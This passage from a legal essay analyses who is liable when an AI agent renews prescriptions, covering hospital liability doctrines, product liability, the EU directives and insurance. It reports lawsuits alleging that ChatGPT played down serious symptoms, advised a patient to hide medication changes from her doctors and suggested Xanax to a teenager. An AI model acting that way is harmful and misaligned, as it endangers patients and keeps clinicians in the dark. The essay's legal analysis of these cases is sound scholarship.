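The captain of the ship doctrine declined once patients could sue hospitals. Pennsylvania abolished charitable immunity in 1965, and in 1974 its highest court allowed a patient to hold a hospital liable for its staff's negligence during an operation. In 1977 the Texas Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital*, ruling that the ordinary borrowed servant test applies to surgeons and that being in charge of the room does not by itself make them liable. The comparison with a ship's captain also became less accurate as surgery changed, because anesthesiologists now make many decisions that surgeons aren't trained to make.

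### Apparent agency

A hospital that is liable for its employees can try to avoid liability by using independent contractors instead. Many emergency physicians, anesthesiologists and radiologists work for separate companies, and a patient in an emergency room usually doesn't know who employs the doctor.

Under apparent agency, also called ostensible agency, the hospital may have to pay anyway. Courts word the test differently, but the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented itself as the provider of the care, and that she accepted the care reasonably believing that the hospital or its staff were giving it. In *Seneris v. Haas* (1955), the California Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an anesthesiologist whose negligence had allegedly paralyzed a patient. A Pennsylvania appeals court adopted the doctrine in 1980.

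The claim is weaker if the patient chose the doctor herself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), an ambulance took Linda Thompson to the hospital after a car accident. Her family doctor happened to be arriving for his rounds, and a nurse asked him to treat her. The hospital argued that she had relied on him because he was her own doctor. The lower appeals court still thought a jury should decide.

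Hospitals often ask patients to sign a form stating that the doctors are independent contractors. In some states, clear notice can defeat a claim that the hospital is liable for those doctors' negligence. But a form that a patient signs on the way into emergency surgery is poor evidence that she understood the doctors were not hospital employees.

### Corporate negligence

Under vicarious liability and apparent agency, the hospital pays for someone else's negligence. Under corporate negligence, it pays for its own.

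Dorrence Darling, 18, broke his leg playing college football in November 1960. The doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes became dark, swollen and eventually cold. After two weeks in the hospital, he moved to another, where surgeons tried to save the leg but had to amputate it below the knee.

In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against the hospital. The jury could find that the hospital had too few nurses skilled enough to recognize the danger to the patient and report it to the doctor and then, if he did nothing, to the hospital's managers. Alternatively, it could find that the hospital was negligent in failing to review the doctor's work or require him to consult a specialist. The hospital argued that a corporation has no power to tell a doctor how to treat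 a patient because only a licensed individual can practice medicine, but a hospital can employ enough skilled nurses, review a doctor's work and require consultations without practicing medicine itself.

The hospital also argued that it had done what other hospitals in the area did. Justice Walter Schaefer replied that custom is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive, because an entire profession may be too slow to adopt a precaution. He likewise treated state regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence the jury could weigh.

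Thompson's case led Pennsylvania to adopt corporate negligence. She was taking a blood thinner before the accident, and according to her lawyers, the staff could see that she was getting worse from too much of it. She bled into her brain and lost the use of her left side. Justice Zappala listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to its patients:

- to keep its buildings and equipment safe and adequate
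- to select and retain only competent physicians
- to oversee everyone who practices medicine within its walls
- to adopt and enforce rules that ensure good care

The patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem and that its negligence was a substantial factor in her injury, but she doesn't have to prove that any particular clinician was negligent. The court decided only that a jury should hear the claim against Nason Hospital, not that the hospital was at fault.

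Justice Flaherty, dissenting, called this a "deep pocket theory of liability" that would raise the cost of care. He also saw no logical reason to confine it to hospitals. Pennsylvania has since extended it to nursing homes, according to the law firm Wieand Law. Courts have been less willing to apply it to ordinary doctors' offices, which have fewer staff and less formal oversight.

### Negligent delegation and supervision

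A physician who delegates work can also be liable for delegating it badly. The patient must show that a reasonably careful physician would not have given this task to this person, or would have given clearer instructions or watched more closely. If a nurse has overlooked two dangerous potassium results and her supervisor lets her keep renewing the same drugs unchecked, the supervisor is negligent too.

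This principle is older than the end of hospital immunity. Even under *Schloendorff*, a hospital had to take care in choosing its doctors. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a hospital had appointed a surgeon without checking his application, which contained false statements about his record. A few inquiries would have revealed that other hospitals had restricted or refused his privileges. After he injured a patient during hip surgery, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital.

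Unlike an employer with vicarious liability, a supervisor who chose, instructed and monitored the nurse with reasonable care is not liable for negligent supervision, even if the nurse was careless. The patient must also show that better supervision would probably have prevented the injury, which is difficult if the supervisor would have seen the same incomplete file as the nurse.

### The English approach

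England's courts began holding hospitals liable for their professional staff earlier than New York's did. In *Cassidy v. Ministry of Health* (1951), a man entered a hospital to have two stiff fingers treated and left with four stiff fingers. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable. Two judges treated the case as ordinary vicarious liability for employees. Lord Justice Denning went further, reasoning that a hospital that accepts a patient takes on its own duty to treat him carefully, whether the surgeon is an employee or a contractor. In *Roe*, Denning made an exception for specialists whom the patient had chosen and employed himself.

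In English law, the standard of care also depends on the post a doctor fills, not on the doctor's own experience, so patients don't have to accept less care from a beginner. A majority of the Court of Appeal held this in Wilsher in 1986, before the case reached the House of Lords. A junior doctor had put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which gave misleading oxygen readings. A junior can often meet the standard by asking a senior colleague to check. This one had asked, but the senior doctor missed the mistake too and was negligent.

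In *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), the Court of Appeal applied this rule to a 25-year-old emergency doctor. A baby's parents had brought her in before dawn after seeing her eyes roll. The doctor did not ask why they had come, because she believed parents always mention anything so frightening. The trial judge excused her because a more experienced doctor might have asked more. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that any doctor in that post should be able to take a basic history. Lord Justice Jackson added that a hospital is liable if it gives a post to someone who lacks the skill for it.

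American courts also tend to judge people by their role, which may carry a lower standard than a physician's. In *Cox v. M.A. Primary and Urgent Care Clinic* (2010), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that a physician assistant must meet the standard of a reasonable physician assistant. A clinic that moves a task from a physician to a physician assistant may therefore change the standard that the patient can enforce.

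The UK Supreme Court endorsed Denning's reasoning in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor, so the education authority was not vicariously liable for them. The court held that the authority could still have a non-delegable duty. An organization with such a duty can delegate the work, but it remains liable if the person who does the work is careless. Apart from cases about hazards, Lord Sumption found that these duties arise when five conditions are met:

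1. The injured person is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. An existing relationship puts her in the defendant's custody or care, and the defendant has taken on a positive duty to protect her.
3. She has no control over how the defendant carries out that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to someone else, along with the custody or care that goes with it.
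5. That person is negligent in the delegated work itself, not in something incidental to it.

A hospital that uses an agency nurse is therefore liable if she treats a patient carelessly. But an organization that only arranges for someone else to provide treatment is not liable if that provider is negligent. Sumption gave the example of the Ministry of Defence, which was not responsible for the negligence of a hospital it had contracted to treat soldiers' families.

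### Why courts make someone else pay

In *McConnell*, the obstetrician was responsible for what the intern did mainly because he had control and could have told the intern to use fewer drops. But control does not explain much of modern hospital liability. A hospital can be liable for a surgeon's negligence even though its administrators can't tell the surgeon where to cut, and in *Woodland* Lord Sumption wrote that a defendant with a non-delegable duty is liable even if it has no control over the place where the injury happens.

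Another reason is that the organization benefits from the work. In *Bing*, Fuld noted that hospitals charge for medical care and will sue patients who don't pay. It would be strange if a hospital could take the fee for a nurse's work and leave her to pay for the injuries.

An organization can also insure itself more easily than a patient can. A hospital that treats 50,000 people a year can spread the cost of one terrible injury over all of them. In *Darling*, the Illinois court refused to limit a charity's liability to the insurance it had chosen to buy, because that would let the charity decide how much it owed.

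Finally, an organization that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Suppose that checking each patient's last blood test costs the deployer $5 per renewal and prevents one $100,000 injury in every 10,000 renewals, which is an average of $10 in injury costs per renewal. If the deployer pays for injuries, it comes out $5 ahead on each renewal by checking, but if the patients bear the cost, it saves $5 by not checking.

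Critics reply that liability without fault discourages useful delegation. Cardozo worried about this in 1914, as did Conway in 1957. A clinic that must pay whenever a nurse's carelessness harms a patient may stop letting nurses renew prescriptions, and some patients will run out of their drugs. Courts also don't reduce the damages a clinic owes because it helped other patients. If its service prevents ten strokes for every patient it injures, the clinic still pays for the injury and collects only its usual fees for the ten patients who avoided a stroke.

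In *Bing*, Fuld wrote that he knew of no undue hardship in the states where hospitals were already liable. His evidence was thin, but American hospitals kept employing nurses after the hospitals lost their immunity. Vicarious liability also applies only when the employee was negligent, so a clinic does not pay for unavoidable side effects. In *Woodland*, the judges noted that most public bodies would have been liable for the same work before they outsourced it.

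The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1956 that the careless contractor should pay rather than the person who hired them, since the contractor was often richer. Lady Hale replied in *Woodland* that large organizations now often outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance.

Liability can make a useful service unprofitable, as critics say. If the service is worth having, the state can subsidize it or help its provider buy insurance. Leaving the cost with the injured patient would make her subsidize everyone else's cheaper care.

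### The renewal case with a nurse

If a nurse practitioner had done the agent's work, the patient would have a strong claim against the deployer and a much weaker one against the reviewing physician.

| Basis of liability | What the result depends on | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's own negligence | Whether a careful nurse practitioner would have asked for a blood test | The nurse or her insurer |
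| Vicarious liability | Whether the deployer employs her and renewals are part of her job | The deployer |
| Borrowed servant | Whether the physician had the right to direct how she handled this renewal | Probably not the physician |
| Apparent agency, if she is a contractor | Whether the patient reasonably believed that the deployer was providing the care | The deployer |
| Corporate negligence | Whether the deployer's own rules and records were inadequate, and whether the court applies the doctrine outside hospitals | Possibly the deployer |
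| Negligent supervision | Whether the physician accepted an unsafe system of review or ignored warning signs | The physician, but only if she did |
| English non-delegable duty | Whether the deployer undertook to treat the patient or only to find her a clinician | The deployer, if it undertook to treat her |

The patient can bring several of these claims at once but can't collect the same damages twice. In *Darling*, the jury awarded $150,000, and the court subtracted the $40,000 the doctor had already paid to settle. An employer that has paid for an employee's negligence can sometimes recover the money from that employee, though employers rarely try.

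If the physician had written the nurse's instructions and they allowed spironolactone renewals without a recent potassium test, the patient could sue her for that decision even though she never saw the file. If the deployer had written them, it could hardly deny knowing that its nurses had no laboratory results.

The deployer's own rules matter most if the nurse was not negligent. Suppose experts testify that a careful nurse practitioner, given the same instructions and records, would have renewed both drugs. The claim against the nurse would then fail. Claims based on vicarious liability, apparent agency and the English non-delegable duty would also fail, at least where they rest on her conduct, because each requires someone to have done the delegated work carelessly. The patient would have to prove that the deployer was negligent in giving the nurse those instructions and so little information.

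## Liability when the delegate is software

If the AI agent takes the nurse practitioner's place again, the patient loses her simplest claim, which is vicarious liability. An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee did something wrong, and in law a computer program cannot do wrong. The patient instead has to show that the developer or deployer was itself careless, or that the agent was a defective product.

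### Why software cannot be a legal agent

Computer scientists call software that acts on its own an agent, but the word has an older legal meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law that courts often follow, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. DeMott, a law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program cannot be an agent because, unlike a corporation, it cannot have rights and obligations. She compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, an instrument of whoever uses it.

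This makes it hard to avoid liability for software. An employer may not have to pay if an employee injures someone while off on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott writes that a malfunctioning program is not comparable. After its website's chatbot misinformed a grieving customer about refunds, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

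The owner of an instrument is liable for only some of the injuries it causes. If a hospital's thermometer reads two degrees low and a doctor misses an infection, the patient has to prove that the hospital chose or maintained it carelessly, or that the maker sold a defective one. A hospital has to pay for a nurse's carelessness even if the hospital itself was careful, but it may owe nothing for a faulty thermometer that it chose and maintained with care. A company that replaces nurses with software could therefore reduce its liability without making its patients any safer.

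### Treating software like a worker

Some legal scholars would close this loophole by treating AI like an employee. Anat Lior argued in 2020 that the people who use an AI system should answer for its harms as employers do. Mihailis Diamantis, in the *Duke Law Journal* in 2023, proposed that an algorithm count as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. In the renewal case, the deployer runs the service and collects the fees, so it would probably count as the employer. The developer might too, since it can change the software.

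However, the analogy does not explain how software can be negligent. Kolt (2026) also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. That is a better objection to relying on the deployer's supervision than to making the deployer liable, because a clinic that cannot control its agent can still switch it off.

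In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should hold the people and companies that use AI to an objective standard of conduct, and that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a machine. A court would then ask whether a careful prescriber would have renewed the two drugs without a recent potassium test, not whether the software was negligent.

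Judging software by human standards can give odd results, though. Suppose nurses wrongly renew ten prescriptions in 10,000 and an agent only four, but any nurse would have caught the agent's four mistakes. Courts could find the deployer liable four times despite the agent's better record. This seems acceptable, because the four patients would have had the same claim against the employer of a nurse who made those mistakes, and the deployer would still have fewer injuries to pay for.

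Jason Chung and Amanda Zink suggested in 2018 that the law treat IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors, much like a medical student under supervision. This analogy suits software that advises a clinician or waits for approval. But a student's supervisor is supposed to see the patient, or at least hear about the patient. In the renewal case nobody did, and treating the reviewing physician as the agent's supervisor would hold her responsible for work she had no chance to correct.

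Another proposal is to make the software a legal person, with insurance or a fund to pay the people it injures. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for sophisticated robots in 2017, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year. A company could give its agent a small insurance policy and leave the agent liable in its place, as it might do with a subsidiary that has no assets. Lawmakers could just as easily require owners to insure their own liability, without making the software a legal person.

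### Product defects

Under product liability, the patient does not need to find a negligent agent, because the claim is about something a company sold. American courts recognize three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a pacemaker with a cracked wire. The maker is liable even if it took every reasonable care. Copies of a program rarely differ, so patients will seldom have this claim, though a corrupted drug list might qualify.
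- A design defect affects every copy. In many states the patient has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

In the renewal case, the patient's lawyer could propose an alternative design that adds a rule requiring a recent potassium result before the agent renews spironolactone. The developer would reply that some patients would then run out of a drug they need. A jury would have to weigh these risks, so a design claim is often close to an ordinary negligence claim in practice.

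### Whether a clinical agent is a product

Companies often argue that software is a service or information rather than a product. The best-known AI ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions in the conversations.

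Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released the app and could control the risk it created. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* examines whether a company that supplies a language model can be liable as a component maker, which was also at issue in the case. If the developer in the renewal case built its agent on another company's model, the patient might have a sixth party to investigate.

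The ruling has limited authority because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and because the case settled in January 2026 before any appeal (Etkin and Joralemon, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, 2026). *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope", but Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places the ruling in a wider trend of courts looking at how software is designed and what it does.

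Conway's distinction would favor the patient in the renewal case, because she is complaining about an authorization that the agent was designed to issue without laboratory results, not about an idea it expressed. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court also treated hospital record software much like a product. The plaintiffs alleged that the software's design had delayed the monitoring of a patient's oxygen after surgery. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) cautions that *Lowe* may turn out to be an outlier.

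The deployer can argue more convincingly than the developer that product liability does not apply to it. Courts have usually treated hospitals as providers of a service, not as sellers of the devices they use. In *Royer v. Catholic Medical Center* (1999), New Hampshire's highest court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective artificial knee. But a deployer that makes this argument is describing itself as a provider of medical care, which exposes it to a malpractice claim.

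### The learned intermediary rule

A company that makes a prescription drug or device usually has to warn only the physician, who decides what the patient needs to know. Under this learned intermediary rule, a patient cannot win a claim for failure to warn if the company adequately warned her physician. Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect developers whose software advises clinicians. When software advises patients directly, no clinician decides what to tell them, so the reason for the rule no longer applies.

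Courts have already made an exception for a similar situation. In 1970 a nurse gave an oral polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes at a Texas clinic where no doctor was present, and the baby developed polio. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached her parents, because it had reason to know that clinics were giving the vaccine without a doctor's individual judgment.

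Etkin and Joralemon set aside Utah's renewal agent because it raises separate licensing questions, but the reasoning in *Reyes* seems to apply. A developer could argue that the physician named on each prescription is responsible, but she exercises no individual judgment if she never sees the case. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that even if she does see it, she may be less able than the developer to detect a convincing fabrication under ordinary working conditions.

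A warning might not have helped the woman in the renewal case. If the website had stated that the agent could not see her blood tests, she would have to prove that a clearer warning would have sent her to a laboratory. But the developer could not rely on the statement alone, because under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

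### When federal approval blocks a claim

A developer with FDA approval may have a defense that Doctronic lacks. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding device review. The U.S. Supreme Court held, eight to one, that federal law therefore blocked state claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements. Patients can still sue over some violations of the FDA's own requirements.

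Most devices go through an easier review, in which the FDA clears them because they are substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker cleared this way, since the FDA had mainly considered its equivalence rather than its safety. A clearance like the one UpDoc received would probably leave most state claims open too.

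The FDA has not reviewed Doctronic's agent, so this defense would not arise in a case like the renewal one. If a developer obtained premarket approval for an agent, regulators would have examined the evidence for it more closely, but an injured patient might lose her claim that the design was unsafe. She could still sue a deployer that used the approved agent carelessly.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

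*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), decided by the Alabama Supreme Court, is one of the few appellate decisions about software that evaluates patients. In 2015, some months after his father died of a congenital heart defect, 29-year-old Joshua Sampson had his heart checked at a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. Staff gave him up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal.

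The report listed his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then essentially told him that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a heart condition he had been born with.

HeartWise's license agreement stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". This helped to show that the doctors were responsible for interpreting the tests and referring Sampson to a specialist. The court added that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, oversimplifies by attributing HeartWise's escape from liability to this agreement.

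Sampson's widow lost her negligence claim against HeartWise partly because her complaint did not allege that either was wrong, or that the program was badly designed. Her experts did not supply the missing evidence. One of them, a cardiologist, testified that the program was built for people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic, not HeartWise, for using it on a 29-year-old man.

The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise, because a jury could find that Sampson relied on the company's statements about the program. HeartWise's brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The developer could therefore face a trial over its advertising, even though the contract left clinical decisions to someone else.

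A similar clause would protect the developer of a renewal agent less. Leaving the final decision to a clinic means little if nobody at the clinic makes one. The agent's protocol determines who gets the drug, and HeartWise would have had to get that protocol right. The developer's marketing could also hurt it. *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, a 2026 commentary in *JAMA*, quotes a description of Doctronic's assessment that says it "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". A company that describes its agent this way would struggle to convince a jury that it had sold only a tool.

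### Lawsuits over chatbots' medical advice

No reported decision yet involves an AI agent that issued a harmful prescription. Michelle Mello said in June that courts had not worked out whether the company behind an agent that renews prescriptions has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet" (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)). The closest pending cases are about advice from ChatGPT.

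In July 2026 a pastor named Winters sued OpenAI in California. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. He also alleges that it repeatedly told him symptoms such as groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, which his doctors attributed to long immobility while he followed the advice. His claims include defective design, failure to warn and unlicensed practice of medicine.

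The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, filed a similar suit in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). In another case, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose, allege that ChatGPT suggested he take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a supplement (ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*).

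No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT is a general tool and that its users decided for themselves what to do. A renewal agent, by contrast, has one purpose and sends the prescription itself. If OpenAI loses, a claim against the maker of a renewal agent would look much stronger, but a win for OpenAI would not necessarily protect that maker.

### The European Union's directives

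The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. It also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

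The directive makes proof easier for patients, who rarely have access to a company's data. If a patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose its own evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

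But information alone does not count as a product. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a chatbot that only gives advice might use this decision in its defense, but the decision would be harder to apply to software that issues a prescription. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, notes that much will also depend on how each country implements the directive.

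In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against deployers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims that a clinic used AI carelessly. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that physicians do not guarantee patients against technical errors in a device. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the developer than the clinic.

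### Insurance and indemnity clauses

A judgment helps a patient only if someone can pay it. Doctronic claims to have a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI called the policy a possible sign that technology companies are beginning to accept some of the liability (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). An earlier example is Michael Abràmoff's company, which has carried malpractice insurance for its software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. According to *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, Abràmoff and colleagues have argued that the makers of autonomous AI should be liable when a provider uses it properly and on label.

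Other insurers are becoming more cautious. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for some management and professional policies. A clinic could have a general policy that excludes the agent and a malpractice policy that covers only the work of its licensed staff.

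An agent's errors tend to occur in clusters, which is one reason for caution. Suppose an agent renews 500,000 prescriptions a year, and one in 50,000 leads to a claim of $300,000. That is ten claims and $3 million a year, or $6 per renewal. If a faulty update makes such errors ten times as common and nobody notices for six months, the year's total rises to 55 claims and $16.5 million. A company with a $10 million policy would have to pay the other $6.5 million itself.

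Contracts between companies can also determine who bears the cost. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Hogan Lovells advises software developers to get indemnification from customers in their contracts, and ArentFox Schiff advises health care organizations to negotiate it from vendors for AI errors. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control the agents and be responsible for them.

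An indemnity clause does not normally limit whom the patient can sue. If she wins against the deployer and the developer has promised to indemnify it, the deployer pays her and then tries to collect from the developer. The deployer bears whatever it cannot recover because the developer is bankrupt or the indemnity has a low cap. A small clinic may have little chance of getting better terms from a large AI company, even though the company knows far more about how the agent fails.

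### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think no one can fairly be held responsible for certain harms caused by machines. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can foresee and control it. The maker of a machine that learns cannot fully predict its behavior, so the machine may cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

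Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If the weapon attacks the wrong people, it is unfair to blame its programmers if they disclosed the risk, or the commanding officer if the officer could not control the choice of target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

The usual reply is that the people who deployed the machine chose the risk. A person who keeps a tiger cannot predict when it will bite, but is liable when it does. Likewise, a company that offers patients an agent it knows will sometimes make unpredictable mistakes has chosen to expose them to those mistakes. The company can owe compensation without deserving blame, just as an employer who took proper care can still have to compensate patients harmed by a nurse's carelessness.

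This reply works better for compensation than for blame. If an agent is safer than the care patients would otherwise get, the company may have been right to offer it, even though a few patients will be hurt. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* stresses how hard it can be to establish who was at fault, whether the data or the system failed, and whether anyone could have foreseen the error. But fault and foreseeability are sometimes also hard to establish when a drug has a rare side effect, and societies still use such drugs.

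In the renewal case the gap is small. The developer and the deployer knew what data the agent could access and which drugs it could renew. They could have predicted, without understanding the inside of a language model, that an agent without laboratory results would miss dangerous potassium levels.

### The renewal case against the developer and the deployer

The patient's best claim is probably that the deployer was negligent in offering these renewals without requiring a recent blood test.

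| Claim | Defendant | What the patient has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence in running the service | Deployer | A careful company would have required a recent potassium test | The state had allowed the service to operate |
| Vicarious liability | Deployer | A court should treat the agent like an employee | Current agency law treats it as an instrument |
| Defective design | Developer | Requiring a test result was a reasonable alternative | The agent may not count as a product |
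| Failure to warn | Developer, possibly also the deployer | A better warning would have led her to get a test | She might have ignored it |
| Misrepresentation | Whichever company made the statement | She relied on a false statement about the service | She may not have read it |

The state's permission would not necessarily protect the deployer from liability. Courts often treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care but not proof, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' legal remedies. A malpractice waiver in the terms of service might not help either. Since the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), many courts have refused to enforce waivers that hospitals made patients sign. Courts are more likely to enforce a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, which could keep evidence about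 the agent's other errors from becoming public.

The developer and the deployer would probably blame each other. If the developer had supplied the agent with a rule requiring a recent potassium test and the deployer had switched off the rule to approve more renewals, the deployer would bear most of the responsibility. If the developer had told the deployer that the agent was safe without laboratory results, the developer would be much more exposed to liability. The patient may not know which happened until her lawyer obtains the contract and the agent's settings.

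Her case would be harder if the agent had read a dangerous potassium result and renewed the drugs anyway, for a reason no engineer could find. If the deployer had tested the agent thoroughly and her experts could not suggest a safer design, she could lose against both companies. But if a nurse practitioner had ignored the same result, the nurse's employer would almost certainly have had to pay.

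## How courts and juries judge the clinician who relies on AI

An injured patient can also sue the physician who worked with the AI agent. Courts are used to this kind of claim, and the physician probably has malpractice insurance. The patient still has to show that the physician fell below the standard of care. If the physician saw the agent's recommendation, it matters because it was part of what she knew.

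### Following or rejecting advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered a physician who gets advice from an AI system about a patient's treatment. The advice can be right or wrong, it can favor the usual treatment or an unusual one, and the physician can follow or reject it. That makes eight combinations. As Ridley explains in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that the physician would be liable only if she departed from the standard of care and injured the patient by doing so. Just two of the combinations meet both conditions:

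- The AI correctly recommends the usual treatment, and the physician gives an unusual one instead.
- The AI wrongly recommends an unusual treatment, and the physician follows the advice.

In two other combinations, the usual treatment harms the patient, but the physician is not liable because she gave standard care. In the remaining four, the patient gets the right treatment and has no injury to sue over.

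Under these rules, the worse decision can carry less liability. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A physician who gives everyone the usual dose gets 90 patients' doses wrong and is liable to none of them, while one who always follows the software gets only ten wrong, but all ten may have a good claim. Price and colleagues therefore thought that the safest use of AI for the physician was to confirm what she already planned to do.

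According to MedTech Dive, they predicted that relying on AI might become a legal defense, and that courts might eventually hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's correct advice to provide unusual care.

### What has changed since 2019

Courts traditionally judged physicians by what other physicians customarily do. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of malpractice law, which defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A new standard of care for medical liability*, 2025). According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it. States can decide whether to adopt the new definition, and Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts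 to keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court went further. It found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and could have saved much of her sight. A potassium test is also cheap, so a court that followed *Helling* could find physicians negligent for approving renewals without one, even if most physicians did the same. Few courts have followed *Helling*, however.

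If courts rely less on custom, a physician who follows unusual advice from AI can defend herself with evidence that the software does better than usual practice. A physician who rejects such advice gets less protection from showing that her colleagues would have rejected it too. Even so, Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI to confirm a decision was the safest course. She thinks that as the software improves, jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice.

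Courts have had little chance to test any of this. A September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* reported that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI might have played a part. Most of the evidence about juries comes from experiments.

### A chemotherapy dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of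 liability.

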